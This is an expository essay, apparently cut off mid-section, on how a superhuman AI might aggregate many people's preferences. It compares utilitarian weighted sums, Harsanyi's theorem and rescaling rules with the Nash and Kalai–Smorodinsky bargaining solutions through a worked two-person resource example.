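# Bargaining solutions and utilitarian sums as rules for what a superhuman AI owes many people

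## What has to be decided before an AI can serve many people at once?

Preference aggregation is the task of turning the preferences of many people into a single choice. Economists and philosophers have worked on it for more than two hundred years. AI researchers faced the same task when they began to ask what an AI system should do when the people it serves want different things. Even an AI that knew exactly what every living person wants would still need a rule for the cases in which they disagree.

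One candidate is the utilitarian weighted sum, which multiplies each person's utility (a number for how much the person prefers an outcome) by a fixed weight, adds the results, and picks the outcome with the largest total. Two others come from the theory of how two bargainers might split the benefits of a deal. These are the Nash bargaining solution, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. Both measure what each party gains compared with having no deal. Applying them to all of humanity instead of two bargainers requires deciding what "no deal" would mean, which the utilitarian sum does not require.

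### From Friendly AI to several users

The AI version of the problem goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky called a superhuman AI that is good for humanity a "Friendly AI", and said building one would require a goal that stays stable while the AI rewrites itself, something nice for the AI to do, and a design that does not wipe out the human species. Rules for combining preferences belong under "something nice to do", which he placed midway in difficulty. He proposed that the AI act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the AI should treat Fred as wanting box B.

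People may still disagree after that extrapolation. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote to settle such cases. Under his proposal, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Weighing preferences by strength seems sensible, but it requires a common measure of how strongly different people want things, which standard utility theory does not provide. He also wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate. By contrast, the utilitarian sum and the bargaining solutions return an outcome for any conflict, however deep, once the utilities are given.

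Later authors mostly dropped the extrapolation but still addressed the conflict. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers individuals, companies or states that jointly obtain an AI agent and must settle how far it will prioritise each of them. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), a robot acts for several humans. The game is no longer fully cooperative, because the robot optimises the aggregate while each human optimises only their own utility. The problem also arises when language models are trained on human feedback, because the people giving it disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) draws on the theory of voting and collective choice to address this. A recent survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), lists a line of work that combines the utilities of different groups through welfare or bargaining objectives.

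### Numbers without a zero or a unit

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If we know only the person's ranking, almost any numbers in the right order will do. Preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known chances, narrow the choice much further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry explains the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the odds until the two offers seem equally good. The utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. So if the offers seem equally good when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam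 has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok comes out at 4, and the new numbers represent the same preferences. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b, for any b and any positive a. The constant b shifts the zero and a changes the unit. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether one temperature is "twice as warm" as another depends on the scale. Ratios between differences stay the same. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, even when both are converted to Fahrenheit.

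Two people's preferences, however, have no shared scale like the one a thermometer provides for two rooms. You and I could rank the three cities alike and accept exactly the same lotteries, yet Cardiff, our first choice, might delight me and be only the least bad option for you, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Nothing in our preferences would reveal the difference.

The same problem arises in a simple numerical example. An AI spends a share x of its resources on project A and the rest on project B. Ana cares only about project A, and her utility is x. Ben cares only about project B, and his utility is √(1 − x). These utilities represent their preferences over lotteries, such as a coin toss between all the resources and none for the project they care about. Ana is risk-neutral, so she values that coin toss as much as getting half the resources for certain. Ben is risk-averse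 and values it only as much as getting a quarter.

If the AI raises x from 0.5 to 0.75, Ana's utility goes up by 0.25 and Ben's goes down by about 0.21. But 2√(1 − x) represents Ben's preferences equally well, and on that scale he loses about 0.41, more than Ana gains. Whether Ana gains more than Ben loses therefore depends on how someone chose to write down his utilities, and the comparison has no meaning until we add something that ties his units to Ana's.

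An AI that could read minds still could not learn from people's preferences alone how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Narens and Skyrms discuss a couple, Adam and Eve, who want to know whether Adam's loss from doing the washing is small next to Eve's gain from not doing it. Because they are comparing differences, it doesn't matter where each person's scale has its zero, but it does matter what units the scales use. Perfect knowledge of each other's preferences does not help them, since "there is nothing to know about the other's units". An AI might instead compare how intensely people feel pleasure or pain, for example, but then somebody has to decide that this is what counts.

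Economists have long disagreed about whether to compare utilities between people. Kenneth Arrow held that such comparison "has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry traces to the neoclassical economics of his time. Amartya Sen replied that a planner who ranks policies by welfare may be justified in using further information, including welfare measurements that can be compared between people. The two disagree less than it seems about whether people's rankings alone support such comparisons, because Sen's comparisons rely on information beyond those rankings.

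### What the AI could bring about

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities, one number per person, that the AI could produce. For Ana and Ben, it includes all the pairs (x, √(1 − x)), and also the worse pairs that result if the AI leaves some resources idle. It also includes the expected utilities that lotteries produce. If the AI tosses a coin to decide which project gets everything, both people have an expected utility of 0.5. Nash used such lotteries to argue that a feasible set is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line connecting any two of its points. A lottery between the two points, with suitable odds, reaches each point on that line.

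Some members of the set are wasteful. Compared with the coin toss, an even split of the resources leaves Ana at 0.5 and raises Ben to 0.707. A change that makes someone better off and no one worse off is a Pareto improvement. The combinations that allow no further Pareto improvement form the Pareto frontier. For Ana and Ben, the frontier is the curve (x, √(1 − x)), which runs from (0, 1), where Ben's project gets all the resources, to (1, 0), where Ana's does. It bulges outwards because Ben loses more with each quarter of the resources that moves from his project to Ana's, from 0.13 for the first quarter to 0.5 for the last.

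Few people would object to an AI that stays on the frontier, but this advice doesn't resolve the conflict between Ana and Ben, because the frontier includes both extremes and all the splits in between.

Bargaining theory adds a disagreement point, which lists the utility each person is assumed to have if there is no agreement. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap items such as a book, a ball and a knife, and each keeps what he has if they fail to agree. Nash set both men's utility at that outcome to zero. Andrew Critch (2022) stresses in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that the usual axioms of utility theory leave the zero point open. The disagreement point fixes it, but the unit of utility remains arbitrary.

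For Ana and Ben, the disagreement point will be (0, 0), where the AI does nothing and neither project gets anything. The choice is much less obvious for humanity and a superhuman AI. Nash assumed that neither bargainer could affect the other's well-being without consent, so failing to agree harmed neither of them. An AI that can reshape the world does not fit that assumption, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the disagreement point should be a world without the AI, a fair lottery, or something far worse.

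### The problem as a relation

With these pieces the problem takes a compact form:

W = F(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ; d)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the people alive when the AI is launched, d is the disagreement point, and W is the quantity the AI tries to maximize. Future people and animals count only to the extent that living people care about them, a choice that is open to challenge. F still has to be decided, as does d if F uses it. The bargaining literature uses the same elements. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines a bargaining problem as a set of utility combinations together with a disagreement point in that set, and names the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as the two prominent ways to solve it.

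Each rule needs something that utility functions don't provide. A sum needs an exchange rate between Ana's units and Ben's, which the weights provide. It doesn't need a zero, because adding 10 to all of Ben's numbers adds 10 to every total and doesn't change their order. The two bargaining solutions need the disagreement point instead of an exchange rate.

Arrow's impossibility theorem makes it unattractive for the AI to rely on people's rankings alone. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* describes the theorem as the start of modern social choice theory. Arrow asked for a method that accepts any set of individual rankings, produces a complete and consistent group ranking, follows any unanimous preference, and compares two options only by how people rank those two. With three or more options, only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences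 always prevail, meet all four conditions. The bargaining solutions avoid this result by giving up the last condition, because how they compare two options also depends on what happens if there is no agreement.

All of this assumes that people have utility functions and that the AI knows them. Some people may not have them. Schwarz's textbook describes Maurice, who prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains to home because staying at home would be cowardly. No assignment of utilities to the three options fits these preferences. Others may have no view on some comparisons, for instance between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects preferences as the basis of alignment even when the AI serves one person. And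 if an AI has to ask people what they want, some will have reason to lie. These are serious doubts about any real system, but they do not favour either the sum or the bargaining solutions, since all of these rules start from the same utilities.

### Three answers for Ana and Ben

With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the three rules choose different points on the same frontier.

| Share x for project A | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Rule that chooses this point |
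|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.866 | |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | |
| 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 | Nash |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Equal sum |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the same utilities in a pie-division problem and gets the same figures for the two bargaining solutions. The equal sum gives both people a weight of 1, on scales that run from 0 for a person's worst outcome to 1 for their best. That is one convention among many, and a different one would change the answer.

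All three rules give Ana's project more of the resources than Ben's, which receives 25% under the equal sum, 33% under Nash and 38% under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The three results differ because of the shape of Ben's utility function. If his utility were 1 − x, both bargaining solutions would divide the resources evenly, and the equal sum would be 1 at every x, so it would give the AI no reason to prefer any split.

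## Why would the AI maximise a weighted sum, and who sets the weights?

Adding up Ana's and Ben's utilities gave Ana's project three quarters of the resources. It isn't obvious why an AI should add utilities rather than multiply them or consider only whoever has least. The best-known argument for adding is a theorem with three premises, which the economist John Harsanyi gave in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

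The argument for a weighted sum has three premises. The first is that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected-utility theory, so a utility function of the kind described above represents them. The second is that the AI's own preferences obey the same axioms. The third is that the AI respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the AI, and if someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the AI prefers it too. Together, these premises imply that the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Critics attack the second premise most, because an AI that would rather toss a coin between two people than favour one of them violates it.

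The example of Ana and Ben shows why the conclusion follows. If Ana's project gets 75% of the resources, Ana's utility is 0.75 and Ben's is 0.5. One lottery has an 80% chance of that split and a 20% chance that neither project gets anything, so Ana's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and Ben's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A second lottery has a 60% chance of giving everything to Ana's project and a 40% chance of giving everything to Ben's, so their expected utilities are again 0.6 and 0.4. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between the two lotteries, so the AI must be indifferent too.

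Let W be the AI's utility, with W = 0 if neither project gets anything. Write a for its value when Ana's project gets everything, and b for its value when Ben's does. Since the AI obeys the expected-utility axioms, its indifference means that

0.8 × W(split) = 0.6a + 0.4b

and therefore W(split) = 0.75a + 0.5b. The numbers in front of a and b are Ana's and Ben's utilities. A similar pair of lotteries exists for every other split, so W is always a times Ana's utility plus b times Ben's. Both a and b are positive, because giving everything to one person's project is better for that person than giving nothing to either, and the other person doesn't mind.

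In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Philipp Peitler and Karl Schlag use pairs of lotteries like these to prove the general case. They add that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later authors to write various new proofs.

### The weights decide the outcome

This argument does not fix a or b. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) is about how agents who cannot communicate might settle on a compromise. Treutlein notes that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum, so an AI that accepts Harsanyi's premises can still pick almost any split between Ana and Ben. If Ben's weight is r times Ana's, the best share for project A is 1 − (r/2)² as long as r is at most 2.

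| Ben's weight relative to Ana's | Share x for project A | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Insisting on equal weights doesn't help, because choosing Ben's unit has the same effect as choosing his weight. If the AI gives each person a weight of 1 but uses the doubled scale for Ben, 2√(1 − x), the total is largest at x = 0. Ana's project drops from three quarters of the resources to nothing, although neither person's preferences have changed.

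### Harsanyi's veil of ignorance

Harsanyi had a separate argument for weighting everyone equally. He considered someone choosing a policy for a whole society, knowing only that they have an equal chance of being put in the place of any of its members. He argued that a rational person would then maximise their expected utility, which here is the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities, and so would give everyone the same weight. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online essay, quotes him as saying that this needs no additional ethical postulates.

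Behind the veil, the chooser has an equal chance of being Ana or Ben. To work out an expected utility, the chooser must also decide how being Ana with all the resources compares with being Ben with all the resources. If the two are equally good, and being either of them with nothing is equally bad, the answer is x = 0.75. If the step from nothing to everything seems twice as large for Ben, the answer is x = 0. The veil doesn't settle this comparison, so two sensible choosers might weight Ana's and Ben's utilities differently.

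Amartya Sen had a different objection to Harsanyi's arguments. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) summarise it, he held that neither is properly about utilitarianism. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) explains that this criticism rests on a gap between Harsanyi's premises and his conclusion. Expected-utility theory is ordinal, which means its numbers only have to rank lotteries correctly. Utilitarians want to add up amounts of well-being, which requires numbers that measure how much better off a person is.

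The gap matters for Ben because his utility √(1 − x) reflects how he feels about gambles. The second half of the resources may do him less good than the first, or every unit may do him the same good and he may just dislike risk. In the latter case, his well-being might be 1 − x, so every split would give the same total and a utilitarian would have no reason to favour 0.75, even though Harsanyi's sum would still be highest there.

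Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that the word "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity that utility could fail to match, so Harsanyi went as far towards utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, economists who disliked utilitarianism on principle tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it, and those who worked with utilitarian sums made little effort to answer it.

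An AI that is supposed to satisfy preferences doesn't need a measure of well-being, so Sen's objection threatens it less than it threatens a traditional utilitarian. Both still lack the exchange rate they need to compare one person's utility with another's. If Greaves is right, we may accept the shape of Ben's utility curve as given, but we still don't know how tall it should be relative to Ana's.

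The AI could look for the exchange rate outside people's preferences. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that comparing people's utilities makes sense, and uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, roughly the smallest improvement a person can notice. An AI could count how many of these increments lie between having nothing and having everything for Ana and for Ben. But this would measure happiness, and people also want things that don't make them happier.

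### Rescaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism derives the exchange rate between people's utilities from their preferences. It scales each person's utility so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adds the results. If someone writes Ben's utility as 2√(1 − x) instead of √(1 − x), rescaling halves it, so the AI still chooses x = 0.75.

Peitler and Schlag reach this rule by loosening Arrow's conditions. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, bars a planner from using people's preferences about options that are not on the menu. Arrow also assumed, without stating it as an axiom, that taking an option off the menu never changes how the planner ranks the rest. Peitler and Schlag call this menu independence. They show that no rule can fully meet both independence conditions if the planner must also obey the expected-utility axioms, respect unanimity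 and ignore who holds which preferences.

Relaxing either restriction is enough. The first theorem keeps the independence of irrelevant alternatives and weakens menu independence. Removing an option may now change the ranking, unless each person has some lottery over the remaining options that they like exactly as much as the one removed. The only rule that fits is to rescale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 over the options on the menu, then add them. The second theorem keeps menu independence and weakens the independence of irrelevant alternatives in a similar way. The planner must then rescale over every possible outcome, feasible or not. For n people, both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes, which is no obstacle for a powerful AI.

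The weights are equal because the AI ignores who holds which preferences. One outcome is best for Ana and worst for Ben, and another is the reverse. If Ana and Ben swapped preferences, these outcomes would trade places, so the AI must be indifferent between them. This makes a equal to b in the earlier equation.

Peitler and Schlag also consider a monopolist who charges students $20 and adults $35, and would charge everyone $30 if the government banned separate prices. The ban would cost students $7,500 of consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) and bring adults $18,750, so it would raise the sum in dollars. If surplus is instead rescaled so that 0 means buying nothing and 1 means buying at the cost of production, students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, while adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the ban would lower the rescaled sum.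 Rescaling makes a dollar count about six times as much for a student, because students have less to gain from the product in total.

The choice between the two theorems can matter a great deal. In an example that Peitler and Schlag borrow, a planner chooses between two policies for five kindergarten children. Under one, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the planner rescales each child's utility from 0 to 1 over just these two options, the extra toy counts as 1 for each of the four, and the cure counts as 1 for the fifth. The planner therefore chooses the toys, by 4 to 1. If the planner instead rescales over all possible outcomes, the scale for each of the four includes that child's own death. An extra toy then adds almost nothing, so the planner saves the fifth child.

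Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining and the wider version for public policy. The kindergarten case is a strong reason not to use the menu version in an AI that makes many small decisions one at a time. If a superhuman AI instead made a single choice among nearly all possible outcomes, the two versions would give almost the same scales.

Those scales would have to include some terrible outcomes. Suppose the AI could also destroy something Ben treasures, which would put him at −1 and leave Ana at 0. Nobody wants this and the AI would never do it. But Ben's range is now 2 instead of 1, so rescaling halves his weight. Ana's share rises from 75% to 94%, and Ben loses most of his resources, only because the AI could do something worse to him.

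### Hibbard's average and the utility monster

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, built a 0-to-1 scale into a proposed AI design. The AI first learns a model of human society without acting in the world. It then asks each modelled person to rate possible futures between 0 and 1 (parents or guardians answer for young children), and averages the ratings:

U = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

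With a fixed number of people, maximising the average rating leads to the same outcome as maximising the sum. Hibbard concedes that adding up different people's ratings has no rigorous basis. He does it anyway because, he argues, an AI that could not combine people's values would have to serve one person, who would then be a dictator. He compares the common scale to "one person, one vote".

Hibbard's scale also limits the influence of the utility monster, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary being who gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would give it everything. Ben on his doubled scale is already such a monster from Ana's point of view. If the AI counted noticeable steps of happiness, a being with a thousand times as many steps as Ana would count a thousand times as much. On Hibbard's scale, it can add no more to the total than she can. But the AI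 then ignores the size of the monster's experience, even if it is real. It also counts someone who would be fairly content with any outcome as much as someone who faces agony in half of them.

Even with a cap on each person's utility, a million people with Ben's preferences would easily outweigh Ana, and an AI might raise its average by creating people who are easy to please. Hibbard removes that incentive to create people by averaging over those who exist when the AI starts, rather than those who would exist in the future it is evaluating. People who die count as 0. If they were dropped from the average instead, the AI could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

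His final formula averages f(u) instead of u, where f is a function that rises more and more slowly, so gains count for more when they go to people with low ratings. He also considered maximising only the lowest rating, in the spirit of John Rawls's theory of justice. He rejected this because no society helps only its least contented members, and because the rule works badly when one person is inconsolable. The choice of f determines how much the formula protects the worse-off. With f(u) = (3u − u²)/2, for example, Ana's share falls from 75% to about 68%.

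This version conflicts with Harsanyi's third premise, at least if the ratings work like utilities over lotteries. Suppose a decision affects only Ana, who can have 45% of the resources for certain or a coin toss for all or none of them. She prefers the toss, which gives her an expected utility of 0.5 rather than 0.45, and Ben is indifferent. But f(0.45) is about 0.57 and the expected value of f for the toss is 0.5, so the AI gives her the certain share although nobody prefers it.

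### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. In the proof above, Ana and Ben agreed that the chance was 80%. Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* shows what goes wrong without that agreement. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

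Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each, while the whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it. Suppose the robot instead promises the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each is 90% confident that the cake is the colour that favours them, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers the promise to an even split. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot keep this promise. If Alice's weight is above two thirds of the total, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below one third, Bob gets the whole cake. In between, the robot always cuts the cake in half.

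To keep such promises, the robot has to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has seen. After the robot sees a red cake, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If Alice did equally well on a second, independent prediction, the ratio would grow from 9:1 to 81:1.

Ana and Ben could make the same kind of deal. Suppose they disagree in this way about whether next year's harvest will be good, with Ana the optimist, and the AI divides the resources after the harvest. Starting from equal weights, it gives Ana's project 99.7% of the resources after a good harvest and nothing after a bad one. Before the harvest, Ana expects a utility of about 0.90 and Ben about 0.91, compared with 0.75 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben under fixed equal weights. Both would therefore agree to the deal, even though their forecasts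 can't both be right.

In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell tested the idea in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using a small grid representing a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight consecutive successful moves. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, which the first party had thought impossible, so that party's weight immediately fell to zero. Desai and colleagues also simulated how much reward the losing party would still expect at each step, since a party that sees it has lost may be tempted to stop cooperating. In the first run, the losing party's expectations stayed high until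 the agent turned, then dropped sharply.

This seems reasonable for two companies that understand the contract they are signing. It is harder to accept for all of humanity, because people who grew up with false beliefs would lose influence over the future as a result. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, by contrast, Fred still gets the diamond even though he is wrong about which box holds it.

One way to avoid the conflict is to weaken the unanimity requirement when people's beliefs differ, as some rules mentioned by Peitler and Schlag do. An AI with such a rule could turn down a deal that both sides like only because one of them is mistaken. A superhuman AI could also tell people what it knows before anyone fixes the weights. If they all came to share the same beliefs, the weights would stay constant and Harsanyi's formula would hold again.

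### A rescaled sum can leave someone worse off

Ana and Ben would both agree to the harvest deal in advance, but with a rescaled sum, someone may have good reason to refuse. Treutlein gives an example with two players who each choose between two actions. If both do what is best for themselves, each has a utility of 0. If the first player switches to the other action, that player's utility falls to −1 and the second player's rises to 3.

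Treutlein rescales both players' utilities by their variance, a method that William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended as giving everyone equal voting power. Maximising the rescaled sum requires the first player to switch. Rescaling the utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives the same result, with a total of 1.75 if the first player switches and 1.25 if not. The first player would be better off with no compromise.

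Treutlein thinks a compromise should make everyone better off, because rational players who expect to lose will not take part. That reason is weaker for a superhuman AI, since the people living under it may be unable to opt out. The requirement would then have to rest on fairness, and a utilitarian could reply that a small loss for one person is acceptable if it brings another a much larger gain. But that reply requires comparing units of utility between people, which was the original problem.

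A weighted sum could avoid the problem by measuring gains from the disagreement point and excluding any outcome that leaves someone below it. Treutlein prefers to use a bargaining solution to pick a point on the frontier directly, then work out which weights would have led to it.

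## How do the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions choose an outcome?

Unlike the rescaled sum, neither bargaining solution leaves anyone below their disagreement utility, which is 0 for both Ana and Ben. The Nash solution picks the outcome with the largest product of their gains above that level. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of the largest gain that person could have had. Each formula follows from four axioms (conditions a solution must meet), and the two solutions share three of them.

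### Nash's four axioms

Nash asked how much two people should expect to gain from an opportunity to bargain. He assumed they were highly rational, equally good at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes.

Nash's Pareto axiom rules out any outcome if both people could do better. The symmetry axiom requires equal gains if the situation looks the same from both sides. Under scale invariance, the outcome can't depend on the zero or the unit we choose for someone's utilities. Nash didn't number this as a separate axiom, because he had built it into his account of utility.

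The remaining axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a rule picks an outcome from a feasible set, it must still pick that outcome after other options are removed. This axiom is closer to what Peitler and Schlag call menu independence than to Arrow's condition of the same name.

Only one solution satisfies all four axioms. Among the outcomes that are better for both people than no agreement, it picks the one that maximises

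(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two disagreement utilities. For Ana and Ben, this product is x√(1 − x). It is largest where its square, x²(1 − x), is largest, and the slope of that expression, 2x − 3x², is zero at x = 2/3. Ana's utility is then 0.667 and Ben's is 0.577.

At an even split, moving 1% of all the resources to Ana's project raises her utility by 2% and lowers Ben's by 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. At x = 2/3, the same move raises hers by 1.5% and lowers his by 1.5%, so the product no longer rises and the AI stops there.

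In Nash's example of Bill and Jack, the product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56. The 12 and the 5 don't show that Bill got the better deal, because the two scales have no common unit.

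### Why the axioms lead to a product

Ana and Ben's case illustrates Nash's proof. Scale invariance lets us multiply Ana's utilities by 1.5 and Ben's by √3, so that the split x = 2/3 gives the pair (1, 1). This pair has the largest product of any feasible pair, so no feasible pair can add up to more than 2. If one did, the AI could run a lottery with a small chance of that pair and a large chance of (1, 1), and the product of the expected utilities would be above 1.

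So the feasible set fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the AI could bring about every point in that triangle, the symmetry and Pareto axioms would together require (1, 1), because the triangle is symmetric between Ana and Ben. The point (1, 1) is still available when we remove the points that Ana and Ben don't really have, so the independence axiom requires the AI to keep choosing it. Undoing the rescaling gives x = 2/3. Nash used a large square instead of a triangle, but the argument is the same.

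We can replace the Pareto axiom with the requirement that everyone end up better off than at the disagreement point. Roth reports this earlier result of his in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979). Any rule that meets this requirement and the other three axioms also satisfies the Pareto axiom.

### What scale invariance ignores

Writing Ben's utility as 2√(1 − x) doubles the product at every split, so the product is still largest when Ana gets 2/3. Adding 10 to all his utilities also adds 10 to his disagreement utility, so his gains don't change. Under the equal sum, by contrast, doubling Ben's scale left Ana with nothing.

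This solves the problem of units by not comparing people's utilities at all, which can look odd when a comparison seems available. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, describes Alice and Bob splitting 100 tokens, each of which Alice can exchange for a cent and Bob for $10 million. Both bargaining solutions give them 50 tokens each, just as they would if Bob's tokens were also worth a cent. The essay points out that once we rescale utilities, we can't tell whether Bob cares a billion times more or is "just using bigger numbers".

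The essay's remedy is to let Bob take all the tokens and pay Alice half of the billion dollars, which leaves both far better off than splitting the tokens evenly. If both value money in proportion to its amount and have enough to make such payments, the frontier becomes a straight line, and both bargaining solutions maximise the total and split it equally. Nash had reached the same conclusion for bargainers with a common currency. However, much of what people want from a superhuman AI may not be for sale. One commenter on the essay also objected that splitting the money equally gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate.

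Scale invariance allows us to shift and stretch a utility function but not to bend it. If an AI knew only how Ben ranks the possible splits, it couldn't tell √(1 − x) from 1 − x, since both put the splits in the same order. Yet with 1 − x, both bargaining solutions would divide the resources evenly. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) warns that an AI can accidentally distort utilities in this way when it turns people's comparisons into numbers, as happens when developers train language models on human feedback. The paper also proves that a mediator who knows only which direction of change each person would like most can't reliably find either bargaining solution. An AI therefore has to learn how people feel about gambles, even if it never intends to gamble.

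### The trouble with irrelevant alternatives

Critics of Nash's axioms have mostly objected to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash defended this axiom by imagining two people who agree that some outcome is fair. He thought they should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other outcomes, since they weren't going to choose those anyway.

Suppose, however, that project A can use at most two thirds of the resources. The Nash solution is still x = 2/3. Ana now gets her best possible outcome, while Ben gets 58% of his. All the options that disappeared were good for Ana and bad for Ben, yet Ben gains nothing from their disappearance. In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Nakada and Nakamura (2025) quote William Thomson's question about the person in Ana's position in such cases: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" *Weak independence of irrelevant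 alternatives* (2025) objects that bargaining power can shift a great deal when options disappear, while the axiom keeps the outcome the same.

A supporter of Nash could reply that nobody was ever going to give Ana more than two thirds, so Ben has no claim to compensation. An AI in particular also has a reason to accept the axiom. If it ranks all combinations of utilities in a fixed order and always takes the best one available, removing options it didn't choose can't change its choice.

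How much the objection matters depends on what the solution is for. Nash was describing what rational bargainers would agree to. *Fair Bargains*, a paper on distributive justice and Nash's theory, accepts that the axiom may be a sensible condition on one person's choices but doubts that fair arbitration requires it. The paper quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thought that people misunderstood Nash when they read his axioms as criteria for a fair arbitrator. A superhuman AI that chooses on behalf of people who never negotiate is much more like an arbitrator than a bargainer, so it can't rely on Nash's original purpose to justify the axiom.

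### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two people. They kept the Pareto, symmetry and scale invariance axioms but replaced independence with monotonicity. In Roth's version, monotonicity requires that nobody end up worse off when the feasible set grows but each person's best possible gain stays the same.

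The Nash solution can break this rule. Suppose an invention makes project B more efficient. Ben is now fully satisfied with half of the resources, and beyond x = 0.5 his utility falls in a straight line to 0.25 at x = 1, where he still benefits from a by-product of Ana's project. No split has become worse for anyone, and the best possible outcome for each of them still has utility 1. The Nash solution nevertheless moves from x = 0.667 to x = 0.583. Ben's utility rises from 0.577 to 0.875, but Ana loses, so she would have a reason to stop the invention if she foresaw it.

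The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the ideal point, which lists the best each person could get if everyone else received at least their disagreement utility. Call these utilities m₁ and m₂. For Ana and Ben, the ideal point is (1, 1), which the AI can't bring about because they can't both have all the resources. The solution is the best feasible outcome at which

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

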